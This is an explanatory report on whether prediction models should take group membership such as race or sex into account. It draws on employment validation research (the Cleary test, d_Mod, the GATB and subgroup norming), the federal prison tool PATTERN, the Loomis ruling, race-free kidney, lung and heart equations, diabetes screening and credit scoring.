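Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B need help, and recall and precision are both 50% in each group. The program then selects 20% of A and 10% of B. The groups have equal recall but a selection ratio of 0.5, so a model can satisfy the researchers' fairness measure and still fail the four-fifths rule.

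In one comparison, they removed the protected attribute from the data and refitted the models. This narrowed the gap in recall somewhat for students and school projects, though it also lowered precision for students. It slightly widened the gap for mental health outreach and made no difference for housing. The sign rule described earlier predicts this kind of inconsistency.

Lamba and colleagues also built group-specific models, either by choosing the best model for each group from a large set trained on everyone or by training models on each group's records alone. They then set a different cutoff for each group to equalize recall. This consistently reduced the gaps in all four programs, but so did applying such cutoffs to a single shared model. Precision was about the same or slightly lower with the group-specific models, apart from a small and statistically insignificant gain for students.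 In the housing data, which at 4,593 properties was by far the smallest of the four datasets, training on each group's records alone reduced precision considerably and reversed the gap.

To separate the effect of the models from that of the cutoffs, the researchers ran a preliminary experiment in which they combined group-specific models and picked the highest scores overall. With this single cutoff, the combined models were neither more accurate nor fairer than the original model. The researchers concluded that the earlier reductions in the gaps probably came from the cutoffs.

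This evidence against the claim is not decisive, because the scores were not calibrated across models. A score of 0.7 could mean a different risk in each group, so a single cutoff can pick the wrong people even if each model ranks its own group well. A fairer test would first convert the scores into comparable predictions of the outcome, then apply one cutoff and report each group's selection rate.

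## Employment validation studies: does one model misfit groups at work?

Decades before computer scientists described aggregation bias, personnel psychologists began checking whether one prediction line fits every group. Their validation studies compare people's scores on a selection test with their performance. For cognitive ability tests, most of these studies have found that a common line overpredicts the performance of Black workers, and many have found the same for Hispanic workers. Where that holds, a model that takes race into account predicts lower performance for minority applicants than a group-blind model does. An employer using it with a single cutoff therefore hires fewer minority applicants, which increases the adverse impact that such models are claimed to reduce. The management scholar Herman Aguinis and several colleagues have challenged the methods behind the finding and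 its generality.

### The Cleary test

The standard check comes from a 1968 study of grades at three colleges by the psychologist Anne Cleary. The researcher fits one regression to both groups:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂M + β₃XM + e.

Here Y is the criterion, X is the test score, and e is the prediction error. M is 1 for members of the group under study, usually a minority, and 0 for the comparison group. The comparison group's line is β₀ + β₁X, and the other group's line is (β₀ + β₂) + (β₁ + β₃)X, so β₂ is the difference in intercepts and β₃ is the difference in slopes. If both are zero, one line fits both groups.

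When the slopes also differ, the intercept difference, β₂, is easy to misread because it is the gap between the lines at a test score of zero, which may be a score nobody has. In the invented example with the lines 20 + 0.6 × test score and, for group B, 40 + 0.3 × test score, β₂ is 20 and β₃ is −0.3. Group B's line is 20 points higher at a score of zero but four points lower at a score of 80.

Researchers can apply the same test to a machine-learning model by using its prediction in place of X. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also run the test without the product term to find the average direction of the error. A negative coefficient on M then means that the common line overpredicts the minority group's performance, and a positive one means that it underpredicts it. They use the test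 to show that adjusting a model's scores to shrink group differences creates predictive bias.

The Cleary test also compares a group-blind model with the two remedies. Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, describe three versions of the regression. The blind model uses only X, the second adds a group indicator, M, and the third fits separate lines by also adding XM. Decades of research on predictive bias therefore contain evidence about group-aware models, although most of the researchers wanted to know whether a test was fair and did not intend to use group membership in scoring.

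### How far off the common line is

A significance test does not measure the size of the misfit. In a large sample, a trivial difference can be significant, and in a small one, a serious difference can go unnoticed. Psychologists therefore also use an effect size called d_Mod, which averages the gap between the two lines over the minority group's scores. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, gives a formula that Nye and Sackett published in 2017. In its signed form, this is

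d_Mod = (1/SD_Y1) × ∫ f₂(X) × [(b₀₁ − b₀₂) + (b₁₁ − b₁₂)X] dX.

The comparison group's regression line has intercept b₀₁ and slope b₁₁, and the minority group's has intercept b₀₂ and slope b₁₂. SD_Y1 is the standard deviation of the comparison group's performance, and f₂ is the distribution of the minority group's scores. A positive value means that the comparison group's line overpredicts the minority group's performance.

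Because the lines are straight, the average gap equals the gap at the minority group's average score. Let d_X and d_Y be the comparison group's lead on the test and in performance, in standard deviations, and let r_XY be the test's validity in the comparison group. Moving down that group's line by d_X lowers predicted performance by r_XY × d_X. The minority group's actual performance is lower by d_Y, so

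d_Mod = d_Y − r_XY × d_X.

In the Aguinis and Smith scenario where group-specific lines cut the adverse impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.37, the groups differ by 0.72 standard deviations on the test and 0.75 in performance, and validity is 0.5. This gives d_Mod = 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.39, a large overprediction.

They also describe a scenario in which the performance gap is only 0.36, close to published figures for African American and white workers. d_Mod is then 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, so one regression line fits both groups and a group-aware model would change nothing. The test still produces severe adverse impact. If the employer requires a predicted rating of 3.25 out of 5, about 16% of the minority group and 39% of the majority pass, a ratio of 0.41.

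The signed average, d_Mod, can also be zero when the slopes differ. If the slopes are 0.5 and 0.3 and the lines cross at the minority group's average score, overprediction of its high scorers cancels underprediction of its low scorers. An unsigned version, which averages the size of the gap regardless of direction, would be about 0.16 here, assuming normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. An employer that hires only top scorers needs to know the gap near its cutoff, which neither average gives.

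### Findings for Black, Hispanic and female workers

The evidence of overprediction is most consistent for Black workers. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used meta-analytic averages, which combine the results of many studies, to calculate the difference between the groups' regression lines. They found that cognitive tests typically overpredicted African Americans' job performance in both simple and complex jobs, whether or not the slopes differed.

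The size depends heavily on the three inputs. HumRRO, a personnel research organization, reports a newer estimate of 0.31 for the validity of cognitive ability tests, well below the 0.5 that Aguinis and Smith assumed. The table shows how the lower validity changes d_Mod if the performance gap stays at 0.36. The test-score gap of 1.0 is a common round figure for Black and white applicants.

| Validity | Gap on the test | Gap in performance | d_Mod |
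|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

These plausible inputs give anything from modest underprediction to modest overprediction. To estimate d_Mod well, researchers need all three quantities for the same population. If they combine the test gap among applicants with the performance gap among employees, they can find underprediction that exists in neither population, because hiring removes many of the people who would have performed worst.

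This problem was central to a dispute about Hispanic workers. In 2020, Berry and colleagues concluded that cognitive tests underpredict the performance of Hispanic applicants much of the time. Their meta-analysis of performance ratings covered 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 white workers in 305 samples, but they took their estimates of the test-score gap and validity from other data. Sackett, Zhang and the same Berry (2023), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, used 119 studies of one test battery that supplied the performance gap, the test-score gap and validity. They found that the tests overpredicted Hispanic performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

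The estimates vary because they correct differently for range restriction. Validation studies usually cover people already hired, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores. This tends to shrink both the correlation with performance and the gap between groups. Sackett and colleagues did not correct the test gap, partly because about 83% of their studies had tested existing employees and the data showed no sign of a shrunken gap. Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that some restriction is almost unavoidable unless employers hire at random or use selection procedures that are unrelated to each other. Sackett's group answered that studies rarely report how workers were chosen, which researchers need to know to make the correction. Taking all three quantities from the same studies makes the finding of overprediction more credible for employees, but for applicants the true figure could be close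 to zero or show underprediction.

Evidence about women comes mostly from colleges, where admissions tests usually underpredict women's grades. Dahlke (2019), in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, found that this difference in prediction between men and women holds across colleges. A model that accounts for sex would therefore predict higher grades for women, and colleges using it would admit more of them. But women's college grades partly reflect which courses they take and how regularly they study, so the result may not apply to supervisors' ratings at work.

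### What overprediction means for selection rates

By the sign rule, a group-aware model selects fewer members of a minority group whose performance is overpredicted. For Hispanic workers, the size of this effect depends on which estimate of overprediction is used. With an overprediction of 0.20 standard deviations, as in the earlier worked example, adding group membership cuts the adverse impact ratio from 0.46 to 0.22. With an overprediction of 0.04, the ratio would still fall to about 0.41, while validity would rise by only about 0.0002.

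One exception is *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures*, which reports on 972 workers at a garment manufacturer. Test scores correlated more strongly with performance among Black workers than among white workers, and a common cutoff underpredicted the performance of Black applicants. At this company, a group-aware model would probably have raised both validity and the hiring of Black applicants, consistent with the claim. The study covers a single employer, but it used objective measures of output and so avoids one of the main weaknesses of the other evidence, which is its reliance on supervisors' ratings.

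### The challenge to the usual finding

In 2010, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued that the Cleary test itself gives misleading results. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples with known differences between groups and ran the test on them. It often missed real slope differences, and it tended to find nonexistent intercept differences in the minority's favor, meaning overprediction.

The first problem is low statistical power, meaning that a significance test has little chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For example, a study might have 50 minority and 200 majority employees, test scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a noise variance of 0.75. If the slopes for the two groups are 0.5 and 0.3, a significance test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about 31% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the study would need about 184 minority and 735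 majority employees. The many small studies from which psychologists concluded that slope differences are rare may therefore have been too small to detect them.

The second problem is measurement error in the test, which can produce an intercept difference on its own, as shown earlier. In a 2019 study of college admissions, Culpepper and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant once they allowed for measurement error.

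This objection matters more for judging a test than for predicting performance. An employer sees an applicant's score, not their true ability, so if the model overpredicts minority applicants' performance at a given score, the employer's predictions are too high whatever the cause. If the objection is right, the test itself may not favor minority applicants, but adding race to the model would still lower their predicted performance.

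#### Does the pattern hold everywhere?

Researchers then disagreed about how much the differences between groups' regression lines vary from place to place. In *Differential prediction generalization in college admissions testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) compared students by race, ethnicity and sex at 176 colleges. The differences varied across colleges even after the researchers accounted for sample size, range restriction and other statistical causes of variation. Dahlke and Sackett (2022), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, concluded from College Board data that the familiar racial and ethnic trends generalize. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded their work.

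Both conclusions can be true, because overprediction can be the usual result even if its size differs between colleges and its direction sometimes reverses. The average matters most to a researcher summarizing the field, but an employer fitting a group-aware model needs the regression lines for its own jobs, and the average is little help if those lines vary widely.

Dahlke and Sackett also stress that researchers should test the combined score used to select applicants. Colleges combine high-school grades with test scores, and many employers combine tests with interviews. A group difference that appears with one predictor can shrink or grow when others are added. Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett relied too much on d_Mod, which they had themselves recommended as a complement to significance tests.

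#### The 2024 analysis

Aguinis and Culpepper then compared how well the blind model, the model with a group indicator and the model with separate lines should predict new cases. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit and adds a penalty for each coefficient estimated, so lower values are better. They applied it to College Board summaries for 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students in 247 cohorts, each made up of one college's entrants in one year. A second comparison covered Latino and white students in 264 cohorts. Separate lines had the lowest AIC in every cohort in both comparisons, and the blind model had the highest.

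If correct, this is strong evidence that the slopes differ, at least in colleges. But such a uniform result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own simulation. In the comparison of Black and white students, the average group had about 120 Black and 1,230 white students. The simulation included samples of similar size, with 1,000 people, a tenth of them from the minority. In those samples, with a slope difference of 0.2, sampling error alone would lead AIC to select a simpler model about three times out of ten. For separate lines to fit best in all 247 cases, the slope differences would have to be much larger than 0.2 nearly everywhere, or some feature of the data or calculation must favor the largest model. Aguinis and Culpepper report which model fit best in each group, but not how large the slope differences were.

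A better fit can also improve accuracy very little. In the same simulated case, with a slope of 0.5 in the majority and 0.7 in the minority, separate lines reduced squared error on new data by only about 0.4% compared with the blind model.

An older research report from ACT used a more realistic test, fitting equations to one year's college students and applying them to later students, as colleges do in practice. Equations that included sex, race or age were often less accurate than a single equation based on test scores and high-school grades. So even when the lines for different groups really differ, accounting for the difference can fail to improve predictions for the next group of applicants.

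### Missing predictors and biased ratings

Aguinis and Culpepper want researchers to explain why the lines differ. They show that the slope a researcher observes in group g is

b_g = β_g × reliability_g + ν_g,

where β_g is the effect of true ability on performance and ν_g is the part that comes from omitted variables, meaning causes of performance that are related to ability but missing from the model. If β is 0.6 in both groups but the test's reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.7 in the other, the observed slopes are 0.48 and 0.42. Unequal mentoring can have a similar effect through ν_g, if a company's support for new minority employees makes their success depend less on what the test measures.

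Omitted variables can also create overprediction. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) studied students who went from New York City's public high schools to the City University of New York. Admissions tests commonly overpredict the grades of Black and Hispanic students, but the researchers found no such difference among students from the same high school. Graduates of some schools, whatever their race, did worse in college than their scores predicted, and minority students were more likely to have attended those schools. A model with race as a predictor would have lowered the predictions for minority students from every school, including schools whose graduates do as well as predicted.

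The employment equivalent would be a missing measure of training or work habits. But a missing predictor can explain the gap only if the groups differ on it. Suppose an employer adds an interview that is unrelated to the test and on which both groups score equally well. The combined score is more valid but has a smaller group gap, so the product r_XY × d_X stays the same and d_Mod does not change. If the minority group scores lower on the missing predictor, including it reduces the overprediction and leaves less for a race variable to correct.

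Biased ratings are a more serious problem, because any error in the measured performance gap changes d_Mod by the same amount. If supervisors rate Black workers 0.14 standard deviations below their true performance, an accurate common line will appear to overpredict their performance by 0.14, as much as the largest value in the earlier table. A race-aware model would build that penalty into its predictions, as in the earlier example of women's ratings. Raters can also err in the other direction. Aguinis and Culpepper describe graders who apply lower standards to minority students, which would hide overprediction or make it look like underprediction. We can't tell from ratings alone which error is present, so the evidence that tests overpredict minority performance is stronger for rated performance than for actual performance.

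### Group-based scoring on the General Aptitude Test Battery

In the 1980s, public employment offices in the United States scored job seekers partly by race on a large scale. The US Employment Service, a federal agency, supplied state offices with a set of ability tests called the General Aptitude Test Battery. These offices referred job seekers to employers, who made the final choice. For decades, the offices made little use of the battery. The agency had validated it for only a few hundred occupations and scored it by whether job seekers met several low minimum scores, which discarded most of the information in the results.

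By 1980, the agency had concluded from meta-analyses that the battery predicted performance in almost every job, and that offices should refer the highest scorers first. Referring people by raw score would have excluded most Black and Hispanic job seekers. The agency therefore had offices convert each person's score into a percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). A Black applicant at the 80th percentile among Black applicants then ranked equally with a white applicant at the 80th percentile of the remaining group, although their raw scores differed. This method, called subgroup norming, has the same effect as setting a different cutoff for each group.

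The Justice Department objected in 1986, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the program. Its 1989 report put the battery's average validity at about 0.3, lower than the agency's own research had suggested. In 72 studies with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees, the average correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for nonminority employees. The committee found that a single prediction line for everyone was not biased against Black applicants and that, where it erred, it was more likely to overpredict their performance.

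The battery allows a direct comparison of norming with separate regressions. The table assumes a gap of one standard deviation on the test, a gap of 0.36 in performance, a validity of 0.3 and a cutoff that refers the top 20% of majority applicants. These round numbers were chosen to resemble the case and are not the committee's own calculations.

| Scoring method | Passing score for Black applicants compared with the majority's | Black applicants referred |
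|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, one cutoff | The same | 3.3% |
| Separate lines with equal slopes | 0.2 SD higher | 2.1% |
| Separate lines, slope of 0.2 for Black applicants | 1.2 SD higher | 0.1% |
| Within-group percentiles | 1.0 SD lower | 20% |

Separate lines and norming both use race, but they move Black applicants' scores in opposite directions. A separate line moves a score towards the person's expected performance, which here is slightly lower than for a majority applicant with the same score. Norming removes the whole group difference in test scores, whether or not it corresponds to a difference in performance. If a fifth of applicants were Black, validity would be about 0.33 with either raw scores or parallel separate lines, and about 0.30 with scores shifted to give both groups the same average.

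The committee nevertheless recommended that offices continue to adjust scores, because a test with modest validity makes many mistakes and these fall unequally on the two groups. With the numbers above, one cutoff on raw scores would refer about 27% of the majority applicants who would perform above the majority's average, but only about 6% of the Black applicants who would perform above that same average.

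These figures are compatible with a line that slightly overpredicts Black workers' performance, because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Among people with the same test score, Black workers perform 0.36 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.06 standard deviations worse on average. Among people who perform equally well, Black workers score 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.89 standard deviations lower on the test. The first difference matters to employers who want the best predicted performance, while the second matters more to capable applicants whom the test has rejected. The committee considered an adjustment based on the second difference, which would give equally good workers equal chances of referral. In this example, it would refer about 17% of Black applicants, nearly as many as within-group percentiles would.

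A drawback of within-group norming was that the people referred from the two groups would differ in average performance by the full 0.36 standard deviations, compared with about 0.11 under a single cutoff on raw scores. Congress banned within-group norming in 1991.

### Separate models for interviews and other hiring data

Studies of predictive bias usually test only whether regression lines differ between groups. To test group-aware models as a remedy, researchers would need to fit both group-blind and group-aware models to hiring data, apply them to new applicants with the same cutoff, and compare validity and selection rates. Few studies seem to have done this.

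The older findings may not apply well to the assessments employers now use, because most concern cognitive tests and linear models. Automated interviews can introduce new differences between groups. Hickman and colleagues report that speech-recognition software transcribes Black speakers and people with accents less accurately. A model that scores the transcripts then has noisier inputs for these applicants, which would tend to flatten their slope. With a high cutoff, separate models would then select few of them, as in the earlier flat-slope example. Better transcription would raise accuracy without reducing how many of them are selected.

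The relation between answers and performance may also change after an employer has fitted its models. Hickman and colleagues give the example of applicants who use language models to complete assessments. If this use grows faster in one group than another, separate models fitted to earlier employees could develop errors of different sizes for each group. The employer would then need new performance data from every group to correct the models, and collecting enough would take longest for a small group.

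## Deployed group-aware models in courts, medicine and lending

Employers have rarely tested group-aware models, but prisons, hospitals and lenders have applied them to very large numbers of people. US federal prisons score men and women with separate models. For years, doctors used race in equations for kidney, lung and heart disease, and many have now switched to equations without it. US lenders may consider an applicant's age but not their sex. In several of these cases, the choice of model changed who was selected much more than it changed accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from applying two formulas to the same records, so it shows which decisions would change but not how people fared afterwards.

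### Risk scores that ignore sex

Courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Women are typically less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex tends to overestimate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this can lead judges to treat women more harshly than necessary.

Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp of 14,310 federal offenders. Probation officers had scored the offenders with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which does not use sex. Among people with moderate scores, the chance of another arrest was 52% for men and 37% for women. If women made up 15% of that group, its overall rate would be about 50%, which is nearly right for men but 13 percentage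 points too high for women.

The score predicted arrests well for both sexes. Risk rose with the score at the same rate for both, but the intercepts differed, so a correction did not require separate models. Skeem and colleagues suggest keeping the tool but interpreting its scores differently for women and men. In earlier work on the same tool, a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white offenders. The researchers therefore warn against leaving both race and sex out of risk scores as if the two raised the same problem.

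### Separate models in federal prisons

The federal Bureau of Prisons uses separate models for men and women. Its tool, PATTERN, adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and completed programs. Each sex has one scale that predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody and another that predicts violent rearrest. The scales differ by sex because risk factors vary between men and women, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

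The scores affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low risk on both scales can earn 15 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programs, while others earn 10. Those at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the bureau applies their credits.

The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) assigns different points to men and women with the same record. A 28-year-old with a nonviolent conviction, eight criminal history points, a high school degree, no need for drug treatment, a clean prison record and no completed programs gets 44 points on the general scale if male and 33 if female. The medium level starts at 40 points for men and 39 for women, so the man rates as medium risk and the woman as low. She gets fewer points for her age and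 larger deductions for her degree and for not needing drug treatment.

The institute tested PATTERN on 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. The table shows how the general scale classified them and how many reoffended, meaning they were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years.

| Risk level | Share of men | Share of women | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended |
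|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 41.8% | 53.0% | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 24.4% | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 23.6% | 6.5% | 77.5% | 69.7% |

Each risk level except high meant about the same risk for both sexes. The general scale also ranked risk equally well among men and among women, with an AUC of about 0.78 for each. The violent scale is harder to judge for women because only 285 were rearrested for a violent offense.

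About 80% of women but 47% of men qualified for the extra credit by rating as minimum or low risk on both scales. That ratio, 0.59, would fail the four-fifths rule used in hiring. The institute did not compare PATTERN with a pooled model, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from using separate models, or whether separate models improve accuracy.

Based on a rough estimate from the published point values, the women in this sample would average about 25.9 points on the men's general scale, compared with 20.3 on their own. Men average 36.6 on the men's scale. About two-thirds of the gap in average scores therefore comes from differences in people's records, mainly women's shorter criminal histories, and one-third from the separate scales. If women's scores had the same spread on the men's scale as on their own and were roughly normally distributed, about 75% of women would rate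 as minimum or low risk on the men's scale, compared with 81% on their own. A pooled scale would probably resemble the men's, because men make up 87% of the sample.

The risk levels had similar meanings for men and women, but error rates differed greatly. Among people who did not reoffend, the general scale rated 29% of men but only 11% of women as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it rated 30% of men and 64% of women as minimum or low risk. Such differences are hard to avoid when one group reoffends less often, because a smaller share of its members have a predicted risk above the cutoff.

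Using four scales also creates more opportunities for clerical error. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, which includes the institute, described four mistakes in the manual and scoring sheets for an earlier version of PATTERN. One doubled the points for criminal history on the women's violent scale. The bureau had to reassess 1,745 people because of these mistakes.

### What adding race to PATTERN would do

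PATTERN does not use race, and its general scale predicts reoffending poorly for some racial groups. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Adding race to the scale would therefore lower Black men's predicted risk and raise that of Native American men, who already have the highest average score. On the violent scale, adding race would raise Black men's predicted risk, because they were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be rearrested for violence. Since the extra credit depends on both scales, adding race to both could help some Black men and hurt others.

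The prediction error has also changed over time. The Office of Justice Programs found no significant difference for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but overprediction of about 2% for those released in 2016 and 3% for those released in 2017. A race-aware model fitted to the 2014 and 2015 releases would therefore have corrected little of the error for men released in 2019.

These figures all count arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offense, particularly for minor crimes. Separate models would learn that difference along with any real difference in behavior. The Bureau of Prisons is trying to collect data on reconvictions, which the institute could use as an alternative outcome.

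### The Loomis ruling on sex in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his sentence violated due process, partly because the risk tool COMPAS had taken his sex into account. The court rejected this argument (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). It reasoned that a tool that did not distinguish between men and women would misclassify both, and that greater accuracy benefits defendants as well as the justice system.

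Not every defendant gets that benefit. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, adding sex to a pooled model lowers the scores of women and raises the scores of men such as Loomis.

The ruling is also narrow because Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that limits how governments may treat groups differently. The opinion quotes an earlier case in which the US Supreme Court refused to let statistics about drinking justify different rules for men and women. The Wisconsin court also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on Loomis's sex, and the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

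Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS scores but must give independent reasons for a sentence. They may use a score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. These uses are hard to separate, since a decision not to divert someone can amount to a decision to imprison them.

### Removing race from kidney, lung and heart equations

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys filter it. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, so their kidneys appeared healthier than those of other patients with the same creatinine level. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new equation that does not use race.

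*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation, which included race, overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 units in others. The new one, which omits race, underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The gap between the two groups' errors therefore grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units, as one would expect after removing an informative predictor.

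These errors matter most near a cutoff. In the United States, patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so the patient did not yet qualify. From January 2023, transplant hospitals had to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time.

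Lung equations compare how much air a person can blow out with the amount expected for their age, sex and height. Older versions set a lower expected amount for Black people, so doctors could regard a low result as normal. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of using race-neutral equations for all Americans. About 12.5 million people would change category for breathing impairment. Classifications of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yet the old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well.

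A diagnosis of lung impairment can help or harm the patient. The same study projected that Black veterans would gain more than $1 billion a year in disability payments. But a worse result can disqualify someone from a job that requires healthy lungs.

Since 2013, American guidelines had recommended separate heart disease risk models for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which has separate models for women and men but does not use race. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) projected that PREVENT would move 53% of adults aged 30 to 79 to a lower risk category and only 0.4% to a higher one. About 14.3 million fewer people would receive or qualify for statins, which lower cholesterol. PREVENT also uses newer data and adds kidney function as a predictor, so this comparison can't show how much of the change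 comes from removing race.

The lung and heart projections assume that doctors apply the same treatment rules to the new results. They don't show whether doctors did so or whether patients became healthier. Comparing kidney transplants before and after the change wouldn't isolate its effect, because the United States also changed how it distributes donated kidneys in 2021.

### Helping one patient and rationing among many

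Some researchers oppose removing race from medical predictions. Manski (2021) argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that doing so would harm patients of all races, because more accurate predictions lead to better clinical decisions. In the diabetes example discussed earlier, the race-blind model led to wrong screening decisions for both Asian and White patients.

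Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, estimated what such mistakes cost. They assumed that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected net benefit of screening is then

70p − 1,

measured in units of the cost of one screening. Screening is worthwhile when p is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. An Asian patient with a race-blind estimate of 1% has an actual risk of about 2%, so missing the screening costs this patient 0.4 units, or $40 if a screening costs $100.

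Most patients would receive the same recommendation with or without race in the model. The recommendation would change for 16% of Asian patients, 7% of White patients, 4% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Black patients. The average gain from using race, across all patients in each group, is almost $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for White patients and only a few cents for Hispanic and Black patients. The gains are small because most patients whose recommendation changes are close to the point where screening is barely worthwhile.

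*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) used the records of 477,558 patients and found that leaving ethnicity out of a diabetes model had a modest effect. The model without ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian and Black patients. For Asian patients, the lost benefit was equivalent to correctly identifying 32 fewer healthy people in every 10,000.

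Better predictions are worth more when a health system has to ration care. If it could screen only the riskiest half of adults, the cutoff would be a risk of about 6%, according to Coots and colleagues. By the formula above, screening is worth 3.9 units to a patient with a 7% risk and 2.5 units to one with a 5% risk. If a race-blind model ranks these two patients in the wrong order, correcting it moves the screening from the second patient to the first, for a net gain of 1.4 units, but the second patient loses 2.5. Without rationing, both patients could be screened, and a more accurate model would take away only screenings that were not worth having.

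Kidneys for transplant are rationed, so when Black patients gained waiting time, they moved ahead of people who might otherwise have received the same kidneys. Jobs are also rationed, so a more accurate hiring model can improve the average result while making some people worse off, including people the employer would have been right to hire if it had more jobs.

Even with perfect predictions, someone has to decide how to divide a limited budget. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that spends $10,000 on rides to help people attend court. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city maximizes attendance, 730 more people appear in court and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If the city gives Black residents half of the rides, 710 more people appear. The more equal division results in 20 fewer appearances, and the simulation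 can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

### Measuring causes instead of race

Critics of race-based equations argue that race is a poor stand-in for the causes of disease. Using it may also stigmatize patients, reduce their trust in doctors or encourage the belief that racial differences in health are biological. Coots and colleagues conclude that the small clinical gains may not justify using race where these concerns are serious.

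Doctors could instead measure the causes directly, or at least find predictors that work equally well for everyone. For kidney disease, Inker and colleagues found that adding cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, made the race-free equation more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups' errors. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues added waist size, family history, income, health insurance and food security to their race-blind model, but its predictions remained wrong on average for each group. Other predictors might work better, but adding variables does not necessarily make up for leaving out race.

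US law does not prohibit race in clinical equations outright. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, the rule has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or certain other protected attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision did not concern race in clinical tools.

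### Sex and age in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from using sex to score applicants, even when this would help women. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of such a ban with a large public dataset from an international lender, in which women defaulted less often than men. They built credit models under rules that allowed or prohibited the use of sex, then compared discrimination, accuracy and profit.

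Prohibiting the use of sex substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. The sign rule predicts effects in this direction when a blind model overestimates women's risk of default. Machine-learning models were more accurate than logistic regression and discriminated less, possibly because flexible models can recover more of the missing information from other predictors.

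The simulation can't show what would happen in a real credit market. As in hiring, the data include outcomes only for the applicants the lender accepted. If the rules changed, people might also apply for different loans, and lenders might change their interest rates. The result would reverse if women defaulted more often than men with the same financial records.

US law treats age differently. Lenders may use it in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as they don't count it against applicants aged 62 or older. The official commentary on the regulation allows separate models, such as one for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else.

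A lender can discriminate even when its predictions are accurate on average for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants and therefore scores people only by neighborhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in each neighborhood default at similar rates, the predictions are correct on average for both groups, but the bank can reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighborhoods. Adding income and credit history to the model could help those applicants, but adding race would not.

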